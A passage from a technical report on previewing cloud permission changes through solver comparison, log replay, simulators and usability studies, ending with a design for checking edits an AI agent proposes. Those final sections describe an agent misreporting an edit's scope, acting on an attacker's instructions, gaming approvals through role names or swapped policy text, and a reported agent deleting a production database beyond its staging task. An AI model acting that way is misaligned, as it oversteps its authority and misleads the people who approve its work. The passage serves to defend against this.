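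A security team at a large financial institution also tried the checker on about 100 accounts not yet in production, using data from Citi, where Shevrin worked. Of 141 searches, 99 found at least one way to reach the target, and the other 42 found none within ten steps. About 60% of the routes had a single step, and some of those belonged to people who were supposed to have the access. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. One was a deny statement that somebody had apparently copied from another account without changing the account number, so it restricted nobody. The capital letter in S2 is the same sort of mistake.

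The checker can run on an edited copy of the configuration before anyone applies the change. A reviewer could use it to compare who can reach a target in the old and new versions, which would extend `gained` to indirect access. Shevrin and Margalit did not test it this way.

The method can miss attacks because it includes only the kinds that researchers already know about. Finding no attack within ten steps also does not rule out a longer one. The method can also raise false alarms. It treats an unrecognised condition as true in an allow statement and false in a deny statement, so it may report attacks that a network rule would stop.

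### Why no tool can settle every case

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied a general form of the approver's question. They thought that a user about to give away a right should at least be able to tell whether it could then leak to people who should not have it. Their model is the access matrix described earlier, with rows called subjects (the principals) and columns called objects. The system has a fixed set of commands. Each tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it.

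A right leaks if some sequence of commands can add it to a cell of the access matrix that did not contain it. A leak matters only if untrusted people can cause it, so Harrison and colleagues remove trusted subjects, such as the owner, from the matrix before checking for leaks.

They proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system. The proof uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a protection system that imitates any given machine:

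- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell.
- A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's current state.
- Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks these rights and replaces them. When the machine reaches a fresh part of the tape, the command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

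The proof relies on an unlimited supply of new subjects, which real systems don't have. If no command can create anything, the question becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete, as hard as the general wildcard problem. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. They acknowledged that this restriction is unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two.

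Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected two errors in the supporting proofs. One was the assumption that commands which delete rights can be ignored in one-operation systems. They also argued that a leak should mean a right appearing where it did not exist at the start, because the original definition can count deleting a right and restoring it as a leak. Whether a right can leak is undecidable under both definitions.

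The theorem rules out a single method for all systems, but it does not rule out answering the question for a particular one. None of these papers shows whether AWS's rules are simple enough for a general method. Shevrin and Margalit avoid the problem by limiting the number of steps and new roles, so their tool can find leaks but cannot prove that none exist.

### Which tools stop at direct access

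Nearly all the tools described so far stop at direct access:

| Tool | Policies considered | Access covered |
|---|---|---|
| CheckNoNewAccess | two versions of one policy | direct |
| Cedar Analysis | one application's policies | direct |
| External access findings | resource policies and resource control policies | direct, by outsiders |
| Internal access findings | all kinds except session policies | direct, by insiders |
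| IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer | any combination | direct |
| Shevrin and Margalit's checker | all kinds except session and resource control policies | indirect, up to a fixed number of steps |

IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer follows only chains of delegation within one request. It does not analyze what a principal could do after changing a policy.

A direct tool can still reveal the first step of an indirect route. Suppose the "reports" edit also let everyone in account 111 change the bucket's policy. `gained` would include this permission, and a preview might show it as one more line next to the contractor's q3 files. The approver would have to recognise that this line matters more than all the others, because anyone who can change the policy can open the payroll folder later. For PassRole, the reference policy in AWS's sample workflow means approvers don't have to recognise the risk themselves. A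 company could add the rights to take on roles and edit policies to the same reference, and the check would then flag the first step without tracing the rest of the route.

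## Replaying past requests against a proposed policy

Log replay starts from requests that people and programs have already made, whereas the analyses described so far start from the policies and consider every possible request. An access log typically records the principal, action, resource and outcome of each attempt, so a tool can evaluate the same requests again under a proposed policy.

### Google Cloud's Policy Simulator

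Google Cloud's main replay tool previews changes to allow policies, which give roles to principals. A role in Google Cloud is a named bundle of permissions, not an identity as in AWS. An allow policy can apply to a single resource or to a project, folder or organisation, and everything inside these inherits it. According to Google Cloud, a simulation has four steps:

1. The simulator retrieves the last 90 days of access logs from the project or organisation that contains the resource.
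2. It decides each logged attempt again under the current policies, including inherited policies and those on resources further down.
3. It does the same with the proposed policy in place of the one it would replace.
4. It compares the two sets of decisions and lists the attempts whose outcome differs.

The second step is needed because permissions may have changed since a request was logged. Suppose a user opened a file in July and an administrator removed that user's access in August. Comparing a September proposal with the July log entry would make the proposal appear to revoke access that the user had already lost.

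Either replay can end in "unknown", so there are nine combinations:

| Current policy | Proposed: allowed | Proposed: denied | Proposed: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | no change | access revoked | access potentially revoked |
| Denied | access gained | no change | access potentially gained |
| Unknown | access potentially gained | access potentially revoked | access unknown |

A result can be "unknown" because a policy contains a condition, which the simulator does not support. If the company had written S3's limit to the q3 files as a condition, and the contractor had already tried to open one of those files, the result would be "access potentially gained". The other causes arise when the person running the simulation lacks permission to view something relevant, such as a role's contents, a group's members or a policy on another resource. Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy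 Simulator* therefore recommends having permission to read the allow policies of all the supported resources involved. The results list whatever the simulator could not evaluate, which is more helpful than the unqualified FAIL that CheckNoNewAccess returns in the same situation.

The simulator covers only some resource types from six services, including storage buckets, databases and virtual machines. If a change affects permissions on any other type, the results list those permissions as not simulated. The list of supported types includes buckets but not the files in them, so the simulator might not replay attempts to read a file.

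A simulation also fails if the project or organisation has more than 5,000 access logs for the 90 days. If each log is one attempt, that is about 56 attempts a day, which a single busy program could exceed. According to Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, the command-line version replays only the most recent 1,000 logs. On a busy project, these might cover very little time.

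A program can give another program a short-lived credential that carries some of its own permissions. Removing the first program's role then also cuts off the second, but the simulator neither reports this loss nor warns that its results omit it.

### A simulator that reports only losses

Google Cloud's separate simulator for deny policies replays only the most recent attempt for each combination of principal, permission and resource. It replays that attempt once, with the proposed change in place, and compares the result with the logged outcome. According to Google Cloud, the simulator reports an attempt that succeeded at the time but that a deny policy would now block. That deny policy need not be the proposed one, so the list can include access that an earlier change removed. Each entry shows how many days the principal used the access and when it last did so, which helps an approver tell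 a daily job from a single visit.

This simulator reports only one kind of change, "Access revoked". The payroll leak came from an edit to a deny statement. Even if an employee had tried and failed to open a salary file last week, this kind of simulator would not report that the same attempt would now succeed.

### Why replay finds losses more easily than gains

Let L be true for the requests in the log. Replay then reports the solutions of two formulas:

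```
gained ∧ L
lost   ∧ L
```

The requests in `lost ∧ L` succeed today and would fail after the change. The log contains many of them because people and programs repeat requests that succeed. It contains few requests in `gained ∧ L`, which fail today and would succeed after the change, because people seldom keep making requests that fail or try to open files they have no reason to open. Some of these few will come from people who had the access earlier in the 90 days and have since lost it.

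Suppose a replay tool supported the "reports" bucket and its files. Replay could miss all three effects of the edit:

- Staff gain the payroll files, but replay reports this only if one of them tried to read one in the last 90 days.
- The contractor gains the q3 files, but probably had no reason to try before somebody granted access.
- Staff lose names beginning with `Payroll/`, but no such files exist, so nobody is likely to have asked for one.

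A replay could give the approver an empty list for a change that opens everyone's salary to the whole company. A solver reports all three differences at once, but its drawback is that this includes the third, which affects nobody.

Replay is more useful when a change removes access. Suppose the company narrowed S1 so that staff could read only names beginning with `handbook` or `q`. A solver would report that staff lose access to all other names, which the author already knows. Replay might show that a program in account 111 reads `rates.csv` every morning and would stop working.

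Even then, 90 days can be too short. A job that runs one day a year has only about a one-in-four chance of running in a randomly chosen 90-day period. The deny simulator's logs can also stop as much as ten days before the simulation, so it could miss a job that began last week.

Uber built its own replay tool after an accidental policy change on an important internal service stopped food-delivery customers from modifying their orders. The tool replays logs through two copies of the decision program, one with the current policies and one with the proposed policies. It keeps 90 days of logs for access to whole services and 30 days for finer-grained access. It does not yet support policies that depend on attributes looked up at the time of the request.

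Uber runs the tool automatically only when a change removes a grant, which about 10% of manual changes do. The tool takes about 30 seconds to produce a report, which goes to the author and then the reviewer, who can also replay several pending changes together. Uber acknowledges that many of the other 90% of changes could grant more than the author intended. It does not say how many bad changes the tool has stopped.

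### How much of a change the logs reveal

Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, measured how much replay misses. Their tool, ACtest, sends requests to a trimmed copy of the real application in an isolated environment and compares the outcomes before and after a change. The requests can come from logs, or ACtest can generate one for every combination of existing users, files and actions.

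They randomly allowed or blocked access to 10% of the resources in copies of five real systems, and counted how many of the affected requests each method found:

| System | Affected requests | Found by replaying logs | Found by generating requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Wikipedia | 930 | 739 (80%) | 930 (100%) |
| University course site | 303 | 242 (80%) | 303 (100%) |
| Research centre site | 710 | 106 (15%) | 710 (100%) |
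| Research group site | 178 | 19 (11%) | 178 (100%) |
| Company web proxy | 4,861 | 0 (0%) | 4,861 (100%) |

The differences come mostly from the logs. Wikipedia's covered 18 years and the company's only 1.4 days, while the two research sites had many old pages that nobody visited. These figures combine gains and losses, so they do not show whether replay is worse at finding gains. Choosing resources at random may make replay look worse than it would in practice, since administrators probably change access to files in use more often than to forgotten ones. Still, 80% from 18 years of logs suggests that 90 days of logs will often miss a good deal.

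Generating every combination took less than ten minutes for four of the systems and 1.2 hours for Wikipedia. This method finds everything only if the lists of users, files and actions are complete.

ACtest can also find exposures that a comparison of policies would miss, because it uses the files that exist. In one published configuration of Drupal, a website-building program, the maintainer added two database files and a rule to block them. The rule blocked names ending in `.sql` but not `.sql.gz`, so anyone could download the `.sql.gz` file, which contained user and administrator accounts. A solver comparing the old and new rules would report only that access to names ending in `.sql` had been removed. The rules had never blocked names ending in `.sql.gz`, but no such file had existed before.

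### Testing one request at a time

Amazon's policy simulator tests only the requests that a tester describes. The tester selects an existing user or role, or pastes in a draft policy, then chooses actions and resources. AWS fills in facts about the principal, such as its account, but the tester must supply most other values used in conditions, such as a network address. If the tester enters the wrong address, the result may not match how AWS would treat the real request.

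Missing policies cause similar problems. Outside the web console, the simulator does not fetch a bucket's policy, so the tester must provide it. If the tester forgets the bucket policy containing S2, an employee whose own policy allows reading everything will appear able to read the payroll files even before the edit. The simulator also leaves out resource control policies, and AWS recommends checking the results against the live system.

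Microsoft's What If tool does a similar job for Conditional Access, a set of rules that determine whether a sign-in is allowed and what it requires, such as a second proof of identity. The user describes a sign-in by identity, application, device platform and type of client program, and can add details such as location. The tool lists the policies that would apply, with their requirements, and those that would not, with the first unmet condition of each.

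The result of a simulated sign-in depends heavily on which details the user leaves out. In Microsoft's example, a policy covers high-risk sign-ins to Office 365 from the United States. The older version of Microsoft's testing tool reported that the policy applied even when the user entered only a name. The new version reports that it applies only if the user also enters the application, location and risk. An administrator who forgets the risk level may conclude that the policy does not cover somebody it would block. The tool also ignores dependencies between services, so a test of signing in to Teams, Microsoft's chat program, does not consider policies on the email service that Teams relies on.

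Single-request simulators are better for explaining one decision than for previewing a change, because to preview a change the user has to think of the right request to test.

### Letting a policy run without enforcing it

In Microsoft's Conditional Access, administrators can test a policy on new requests instead of past ones by turning it on in report-only mode. The system then evaluates the policy at every real sign-in and logs the result, but does not enforce it. The log shows whether the policy's conditions matched and whether the user met its requirements, failed them, or would have had to do something, such as confirm the sign-in on a phone. To preview an edit, an administrator makes a report-only copy of the policy with the edit and compares its results with those of the enforced original.

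In report-only mode, each sign-in supplies the location and device, so nobody has to guess them. A one-week trial covers only the people who sign in that week, so covering more people takes longer. Users may also notice the trial, because a report-only policy that requires an approved device can repeatedly ask people on Apple and Android devices to choose a certificate.

Report-only mode has the same weakness as replay when an edit loosens a policy. Newly granted access appears in the logs only if someone attempts a sign-in that the enforced policy blocks and the report-only copy would allow. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025), each of Microsoft's Conditional Access tools fills a specific gap, but none covers the whole process from design to troubleshooting after deployment.

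### Inferring a change from the log alone

P-Diff, a 2019 tool described in *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* by Xiang, Wu and colleagues, also uses the log, but to detect policy changes after they take effect, without consulting the policy. It learns a decision tree, similar to Margrave's diagrams, with questions such as "is the file under `/proj`?" Each branch ends in a history of allowed and denied requests, so the tree can represent a rule that changed over time. When a new request's outcome differs from the tree's prediction, P-Diff flags a possible policy change. By default, it notifies administrators only when a request succeeds that the learned rule would have denied.

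P-Diff found 93 of 99 changes in five systems and raised 12 false alarms. Only the 25 changes from Wikipedia were real, and P-Diff found all of them without a false alarm. No record of changes was available for the other four systems, so theirs were randomly generated and the outcomes filled in to match. The misses mostly involved rarely used resources. P-Diff also correctly traced suspicious requests back to the change that allowed them in 283 of 303 tests.

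P-Diff would probably do badly on the payroll leak. If nobody outside PayrollAdmin had ever tried to open the payroll files, every logged request for them would have succeeded, and P-Diff's decision tree might have learned that anyone may read them. The first other employee to open a salary file would then match the learned rule and trigger no alert. Even with some failed attempts in the log, the alert would come only after somebody had read a salary.

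### Possible access and used access

The families answer different questions:

| Family | What it takes in | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver comparison | old and new policies | What could anyone do that they could not do before, and the reverse? | whether a difference affects anybody, and files that a policy newly exposes only because they now exist |
| Log replay | old and new policies, past requests | Which recent requests would turn out differently? | anything nobody tried in the period |
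| Generated requests | old and new configurations, lists of users, files and actions | Which existing users would gain or lose which existing files? | anything not on the lists, including future files |
| Single-request simulator | policies and one described request | Would this request succeed, and which policy decides it? | every request the user does not test |
| Report-only mode | proposed policy, live requests | What would this policy do to people signing in now? | anyone who does not sign in during the trial |
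| Inference from logs | the log alone | Has access already changed? | rarely used resources, and any harm done before the alert |

A preview could use a solver to find all the differences and the log to sort the losses. In the "reports" bucket, the loss of `Payroll/*` would rank last because nobody has used those names, while a loss that would stop the morning program from reading `rates.csv` would rank first. Sorting the gains by the log would be a mistake, because nobody outside PayrollAdmin has used the payroll files either, so the salary leak would also rank last. A list of existing files is a better guide for gains, since it would show that `payroll/` contains salary files and `Payroll/` contains nothing.

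## How well people understand displays of effective permissions

Even a complete, well-sorted preview fails if the approver draws the wrong conclusion from it. Developers have measured the speed and correctness of their tools but have seldom watched anyone read the output. *Visualization for Access Control Policy Analysis Results Using Multi-level Grids* makes the same criticism of research on policy analysis, including the comparison of two policy versions, and proposes showing the results as a grid.

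The most closely related experiments tested whether people set file permissions on office computers more accurately when the screen showed the resulting access as well as the rules.

### The Windows XP dialog and Salmon

*Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) describes a typical difficulty. Jana, a teaching assistant in a fictional music department, needs to edit a handout but cannot. She belongs to one group with an allow rule for the file and another with a deny rule, and in Windows the deny takes precedence. The permissions dialog in Windows XP shows the rules for one user or group at a time. An administrator who selects Jana and ticks "allow" sees the setting they wanted, but Jana still cannot edit the file because the group's deny overrides her new rule. Windows could display her effective permissions,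 but only after three clicks, and many study participants never looked and assumed they had finished.

An alternative dialog called Salmon displayed effective permissions. In an experiment with 24 users, it raised accuracy as much as fourfold on one representative task. It also reduced goal errors, which are mistakes about what needs to be done rather than slips in doing it, by 94%. The fourfold gain is the best result for a single task, so it is not a reliable estimate of the average benefit.

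### Expandable Grids

The Expandable Grid replaces the list of rules with the access matrix. Principals run along the top, and files and folders run down the side. Each square shows the effective permission, green for allowed and red for denied. The user can open a group or folder to see its members, and click a square to change it.

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues compared the grid with the Windows XP dialog in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (2008). The participants were 36 engineering undergraduates, according to Endert's course slides, *Visualization* (2009). Their tasks included viewing and changing permissions, comparing groups and resolving conflicts between rules. One task simulated "Memogate", a case of improper access to the files of the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

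*Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep*, a set of slides by co-author Bauer (2009), gives results for nine kinds of task, each in a small and a large version. The grid's users were more accurate in 13 of the 18 comparisons, equally accurate in two, and less accurate in three. Where the dialog's users were more accurate, the widest gap was 83% to 67%. In three comparisons almost nobody using the dialog succeeded (0%, 0% and 6%), while at least 61% of the grid's users did. The grid was also faster in 14 of the 15 comparisons that have times for both displays, often by half a minute or more.

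These are large effects, but the researchers changed both the display and the way conflicts between rules were settled. With the grid, the most recent rule won, so clicking a square always worked because it created a new rule. In Windows, an old deny rule could override a new allow rule. Bauer acknowledges that it could not be determined from the study whether the grid or the new way of settling conflicts had helped.

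### Separating the display from the rules

The 2009 study separated the two. Reeder and colleagues recruited 54 students in science, engineering and mathematics who used computers daily but had never worked as system administrators. They divided the students equally among three combinations:

- the Windows dialog with the Windows rules
- the grid with the Windows rules
- the grid with a new rule, under which the more specific statement wins, so that a rule for Jana beats a rule for her group

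Under the new rule, a deny wins only when neither statement is more specific overall. In Windows, a deny wins when two conflicting rules concern the same file but different principals, while a rule for a file overrides a rule for the folder that contains it.

The participants managed a simulated file server with about 500 principals and 500 files and folders. In ten minutes of training, the experimenter explained that effective permissions can differ from the rules, but not how the rules combine. A task counted as correct only if the final permissions matched the goal and the participant had changed nothing else. The report covers six tasks:

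| Task | Goal | Windows dialog, Windows rules | Grid, Windows rules | Grid, specific rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | keeps his access after joining a group | 0% | 6% | 56% |
| Kent | loses his access after a demotion | 78% | 88% | 50% |
| Lance | has no access after leaving a group | 0% | 39% | 94% |
| Adria | has access after leaving a group | 39% | 83% | 61% |
| Jana | gains access despite a group's deny | 44% | 11% | 89% |
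| Pablo | gains access despite a group's deny | 39% | 22% | 72% |
| All six | | 33% | 42% | 70% |

In *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), changing the rule raised overall accuracy by 29 percentage points, and changing the display alone raised it by about 8. The paper stresses the first result, with significant differences in five of the six tasks.

The second result matters more for previews, because an approver cannot choose how AWS or Cedar settles conflicts. The 8-point difference is 45 correct answers out of 108 versus 36. The 2009 report attributes this improvement to the grid, but its statistical tests compare each of these two groups only with the third, not with each other. The effect also went in opposite directions on different tasks, which the average does not show.

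### Where the grid helped

The Lance task is the closest to the payroll leak. Lance is no longer this year's head teaching assistant, and the participant must remove him from this year's group, leave him in last year's, and make sure he cannot open any file in an administrative folder. This year's group has a deny rule for the gradebook in that folder, and last year's has an allow rule. Removing Lance from this year's group looks like a revocation, but it removes the deny rule that kept him out of the gradebook. He has a deny rule of his own for the whole folder, but in Windows the allow rule for the single file overrides it, so he can now open the gradebook.

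None of the 18 people using the Windows dialog got this right, while seven of the 18 using the grid did with the same rules. The grid evidently revealed something that the dialog hid, but 11 people still failed even though a green square on the screen showed the answer. In AWS or Cedar, Lance's own deny would still have blocked access, though other edits that remove a deny can grant access in the same way.

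Adria's case is the reverse, in that she must have access after leaving a group, and under the Windows rules removing her from the group is enough. Only 39% of people using the dialog completed the task, compared with 83% of those using the grid. The study includes no explanation for the failures, but some people probably made changes nobody had asked for because the dialog gave them no easy way to see that they were done. If so, a preview is also useful for confirming that a change has only its intended effect.

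### Where it did not help

On the Jana task, when both interfaces used the Windows rules, two of 18 people succeeded with the grid and eight with the dialog. With so few people, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, but people also did worse with the grid on the Pablo task, which has the same structure.

The grid correctly showed that Jana had no access, but her red squares stayed red when a participant clicked them, because the group's deny overrode the new rule. The participant then had to find the group and either remove Jana from it or change its rule, without affecting anyone else. The dialog did display group rules, which may be why more of its users found the cause, though Reeder and colleagues do not test this.

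An approver could have the same trouble with the "reports" bucket. A line stating that account 111 gains access to the payroll files shows enough harm to reject the change, but it doesn't show that a capital letter in S2 is the cause. To fix the change, its author also needs the policy text and some indication of which statement stopped applying.

Kent's task shows that people can overlook access that is in plain view and easy to remove. Kent is a teaching assistant whose instructor demotes him to student for poor work. He has personal rules that let him read and edit the gradebook and attendance files, while the student group has deny rules for both. Under the Windows rules, the group's deny rules take precedence, so moving him to the student group is enough, and 88% of the grid's users succeeded. Under the new rule, his personal permissions still apply after the move. The grid showed them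 in green, and a few clicks would have removed them, but only half the participants succeeded.

Some of these failures probably had other causes, since 44% of participants failed Charles's task even though it needed no extra step under the new rule. But in Jana's task, where the instructions named the person, the file and the missing permission, 89% of the people with the same display and rule succeeded. This suggests that people do better when they are told which square is wrong. Approvers don't get that help, because they review a change to find out whether anything is wrong with it.

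Kent's task also shows a drawback of the new rule, which the researchers prefer. They argue that it makes exceptions easy, and that people who cannot express the policy they want may settle for one that allows too much. But an exception can outlive its purpose, as Kent's did, and a rule under which deny always wins prevents this. Reeder and colleagues accept this risk because they think a grid makes leftover permissions easier to notice, though the 50% success rate on Kent's task is weak support for that.

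### From students to cloud reviewers

These experiments date from the Windows XP era and their participants were mostly students, so the results are a loose guide to how a professional would review a cloud policy. Endert lists the participants' lack of administration experience as the main weakness of the 2008 study. Reeder and colleagues regarded their participants as typical of novice and occasional policy authors, for whom the results are probably most reliable. A cloud engineer already knows that an explicit deny overrides an allow, which the students had to work out, so the engineer would presumably make fewer mistakes on Jana's task and might benefit less from a display. Experience may not help as much with a change like the payroll edit, where the rule is familiar but the altered letter is easy to miss.

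The students also made the changes themselves and could keep adjusting them until the screen looked right, whereas an approver accepts or rejects somebody else's finished change. The studies scored only the final permissions, so the scores do not separate noticing a problem from repairing it. Some participants who failed Charles's task may have noticed that he had lost his files but not found a way to restore them, and as approvers they would have made the correct decision. The low scores could therefore understate how well a display supports review.

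The grid also showed one set of permissions rather than the difference between two. To review a change with it, an approver would have to compare two grids of up to 250,000 squares for each action. A preview built from `gained` and `lost` would show only the squares that change colour. It could also show access that a grid of existing principals and files cannot, such as access by the unknown staff of account 222 or access to names beginning with `Payroll/`, which no file has yet.

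Reeder and colleagues note that they could not recreate the situation where an author has to remember the intention behind a setting made weeks or months before. This limit matters for review because an approver who never knew the intention normally has to work without it.

The participants were also concentrating on permissions because the experimenter had asked them to, whereas people at work usually have something else to do. In *Studying Access-control Usability in the Lab*, Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues describe four studies in which they tried to reproduce working conditions by testing a permissions display while participants did another task. They wanted to know whether people notice more permission errors when the settings appear on the main screen than when they must open a second one. Each study had problems with its method that affected the results, so the researchers kept revising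 the design. A similar study of approvers could have the same difficulty, since asking people to look for bad permissions makes them more watchful than they would normally be.

The thesis *Proximity Displays for Access Control* proposes showing who can access an item, such as a file or photo, next to its name or thumbnail. AWS's sample workflow similarly posts a failed check as a comment beside the proposed change during review.

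### The experiment nobody has run

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared reviewers' decisions on permission changes with and without a computed difference, whether the changes were written by people or by AI. The case for previews therefore rests on the properties of the tools and on studies of people doing a related job.

The experiment would not be hard to design. Its participants should be people who approve cloud permission changes at work. Each proposal would come with a sentence giving its purpose, such as "Let the contractor read the third-quarter figures", because a reviewer can only judge access against an intention. Each reviewer would see some changes in each of three forms. For the "reports" edit, these would be:

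| Display | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Text only | one added statement and one altered letter |
| Text and verdict | the same, with FAIL and the number of one statement |
| Text and findings | the same, with one line each for the payroll files and q3 files gained and the `Payroll/` names lost |

The verdict is worth testing separately because AWS's CheckNoNewAccess currently returns its result in that form. The designers would rotate the displays so that each change appears in all three forms but no reviewer sees the same change twice. Otherwise, one display might get easier changes than the others.

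The harmful changes should vary in how easy they are to spot in the text. A new wildcard is fairly visible, so the findings may add little, but they may add a great deal for the capital letter in S2, which is nearly invisible. Other useful cases are the rewrite that locks owners out of their private photos, and a change that adds the right to edit the policy among several routine permissions. The last case tests whether reviewers recognise the importance of the dangerous line when the findings include it. The harmless changes should include long rewrites that leave access unchanged, since a reviewer with only the text might reject these.

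Most of the proposed changes should be harmless, as they are in ordinary work. If 60 reviewers each judged 36 changes, including six harmful ones, every display would receive 120 decisions on harmful changes. If reviewers catch half of the harmful changes with the text alone and 70% with findings, about 93 independent decisions per display would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Decisions by one person are not fully independent, so the margin between 93 and 120 is smaller than it looks. The 2009 study had 18 people per group, too few to detect a difference of this size reliably on any single task.

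A red FAIL might make people reject all changes more often, which would look like an improvement if the researchers counted only rejections of harmful changes. They should therefore record how often people reject harmful and harmless changes, and how long they take. They should also ask anyone who rejects a change to name the access that should not be granted, since a reviewer might reject the "reports" edit because `q3*` looks too broad, without noticing the payroll leak.

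The study could also attach an explanation written by a language model to half of the proposals. Some explanations would describe the intended effect correctly but omit the unintended one. If these incomplete explanations lead reviewers who see only the policy text to approve more harmful changes, but don't have that effect on reviewers who also see the findings, then the findings protect reviewers from persuasive but incomplete explanations. A few findings could also overstate the access, for example by listing the whole "reports" bucket when the contractor gains only the q3 files. Reviewers who then reject a harmless change are relying on the tool even though the policy text in front of them shows the error.

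## Previewing a permission change that an AI agent proposes

Suppose an employee tells an AI agent, "Give the contractor access to the third-quarter reports." The agent is a language model with tools, one of which can replace the policy of the "reports" bucket. The agent drafts the edit from the first example, which adds a statement, S3, for account 222 and introduces a capital letter in S2. Before the edit takes effect, a separate program works out who would gain or lose access, then allows the change, blocks it or asks a person.

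### From the draft to a decision

The program works from the agent's tool call, not from the agent's description of it. The call contains a bucket name and a new policy text, and the program holds the call until there is a decision. This works only if the agent has no other way to change the policy. An agent that also had the company's cloud credentials could change it by running a command directly.

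The program then builds the policy that the change would produce. If the call contains only an added statement, the program adds it to the current policy, which it fetches from the storage service because the agent's copy may be out of date.

It also fetches the other policies that apply. Suppose it finds 212 employees whose identity policies let them use the access that S1 grants. It cannot fetch anything from the contractor's account.

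With these policies in one formula, the solver finds the same three differences as before, but we now know that the payroll files would be open to 212 specific employees, where previously the share of staff was unknown. A listing of the bucket shows 36 file names that begin with `payroll/`, 14 with `q3` and none with `Payroll/`.

Comparing this result with what the user asked for is harder, because the request is a sentence and the solver needs a formula. A reasonable translation is:

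```
expected   = "222/" prefixOf p ∧ a = "read" ∧ "q3" prefixOf r
unexpected = (gained ∧ ¬expected) ∨ lost
```

The contractor's access satisfies `expected`, and the other two differences satisfy `unexpected`.

The agent should not write `expected` itself, since it could fit the formula to its own draft, including any mistake. A separate model could translate the user's request before reading anything else, and the user could confirm the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called PAuth that derives such limits from natural language. The paper warns that dividing up a task can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. Even "the third-quarter reports" is ambiguous if one of the 14 files is `q3-salaries.csv`, so the program should let the approver see the file names.

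The program can also test whether the request needs each part of the edit. Without the capital letter in S2, the contractor could still read the q3 files, so the request does not need that part. *SkillScope* (2026) uses a similar test on agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. It replays a task with a suspicious action removed or disabled, and confirms the action as excessive if the user's prompt does not authorise it or the task does not need it.

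The results then lead to a decision. If several rows apply, the strictest one does:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Nobody gains or loses access | allow without a prompt |
| People only lose access | allow if the user asked for this or the logs show nobody using the access, otherwise ask |
| All gains match the request | ask, with a short message |
| Some gains do not match the request | ask, with those gains first |
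| The agent's own permissions grow | always ask a person |
| The solver runs out of time, or a policy is missing | ask, and show the result as unknown |
| The change breaks a fixed rule | block |

If the company keeps the fixed reference policy for the payroll files, the program blocks the edit and sends the agent the reason. The agent can then drop the capital letter and resubmit S3 alone. Without a reference policy, the edit goes to a person.

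### Two messages about the same edit

The agent's own summary might read:

```
This change lets the contractor (account 222) read the third-quarter
reports. Access is read-only and limited to files whose names begin
with "q3". I also made the capitalisation in the payroll rule
consistent. Payroll files remain restricted to PayrollAdmin.
```

The program's message would be:

```
PROPOSED CHANGE to the policy of the "reports" bucket
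Request: "Give the contractor access to the third-quarter reports"

NOT PART OF THE REQUEST
  212 employees gain   read payroll/*    36 files now
  212 employees lose   read Payroll/*    no files now
  Cause: S2 now covers Payroll/* instead of payroll/*

PART OF THE REQUEST
  Account 222 (outside the company) gains   read q3*    14 files now

UNKNOWN
  Which people in account 222 will get this access.
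  That account's administrators decide.

[Reject]   [Approve this exact change]
```

Only the second message shows that 212 people could open the salary files. It also shows that the company cannot tell who will read the q3 files.

The first three sentences of the agent's summary are true. The last one is false, but an agent could write it in good faith, since S2 still restricts something called "Payroll" to PayrollAdmin. An agent acting on an attacker's instructions could write the same words, and the approver could not tell the two cases apart.

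The "Cause" line is there because people in the Jana task could see the wrong result but not the rule behind it. The program can find the cause by undoing each edit separately and repeating the comparison. Restoring the lower-case letter removes both unexpected lines, while deleting S3 removes neither. This method finds no cause if two edits each open the same files, because undoing only one leaves the files open.

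The agent's summary is still useful because only the agent can explain why it changed S2. The approver could see it below the computed lines, labelled as the agent's explanation. Nobody has run the experiment that would also test whether a fluent explanation distracts people from those lines.

### Keeping the agent out of the description

The computed message is trustworthy only if the agent cannot influence it. The program needs its own permission to read policies, and the agent must not supply the baseline, the list of other policies or any of the wording. An agent that can create roles could still influence the message through their names, for example by calling one "approved-by-security". Showing the account number and creation date beside each name would help.

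An agent's account of an action's scope can be a guess. In spring 2026, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes car rental software, along with its backups. The agent was supposed to do routine work in a staging (test) environment. When the founder questioned it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". A model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the deletion did reach beyond staging, and an agent's summary of a policy edit could be wrong about scope in the same way.

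### Approving one exact change

An approval should cover only the exact policy text the program analysed. The program can store a fingerprint of that text, a short code that changes if any character does, and refuse to apply any policy with a different fingerprint. Otherwise an agent could get approval for S3 alone and then submit the version with the capital letter.

The other policies can also change between approval and application. Suppose somebody approves the corrected edit, which is limited to S3, at ten o'clock. At noon a colleague adds a statement to the bucket policy that denies outsiders access to all files from an unannounced acquisition, including `q3-merger.pdf`. If the agent's tool then replaces the whole policy with the text approved at ten, it removes the new deny and the contractor can read the file. The approval should therefore lapse when any policy used in the comparison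 changes.

In a large account this might happen every few minutes. The program could repeat the comparison automatically and ask again only if the result differs. In the example it would differ, because replacing the noon version now lets the contractor read a file they otherwise could not.

### Passing harmless changes without a prompt

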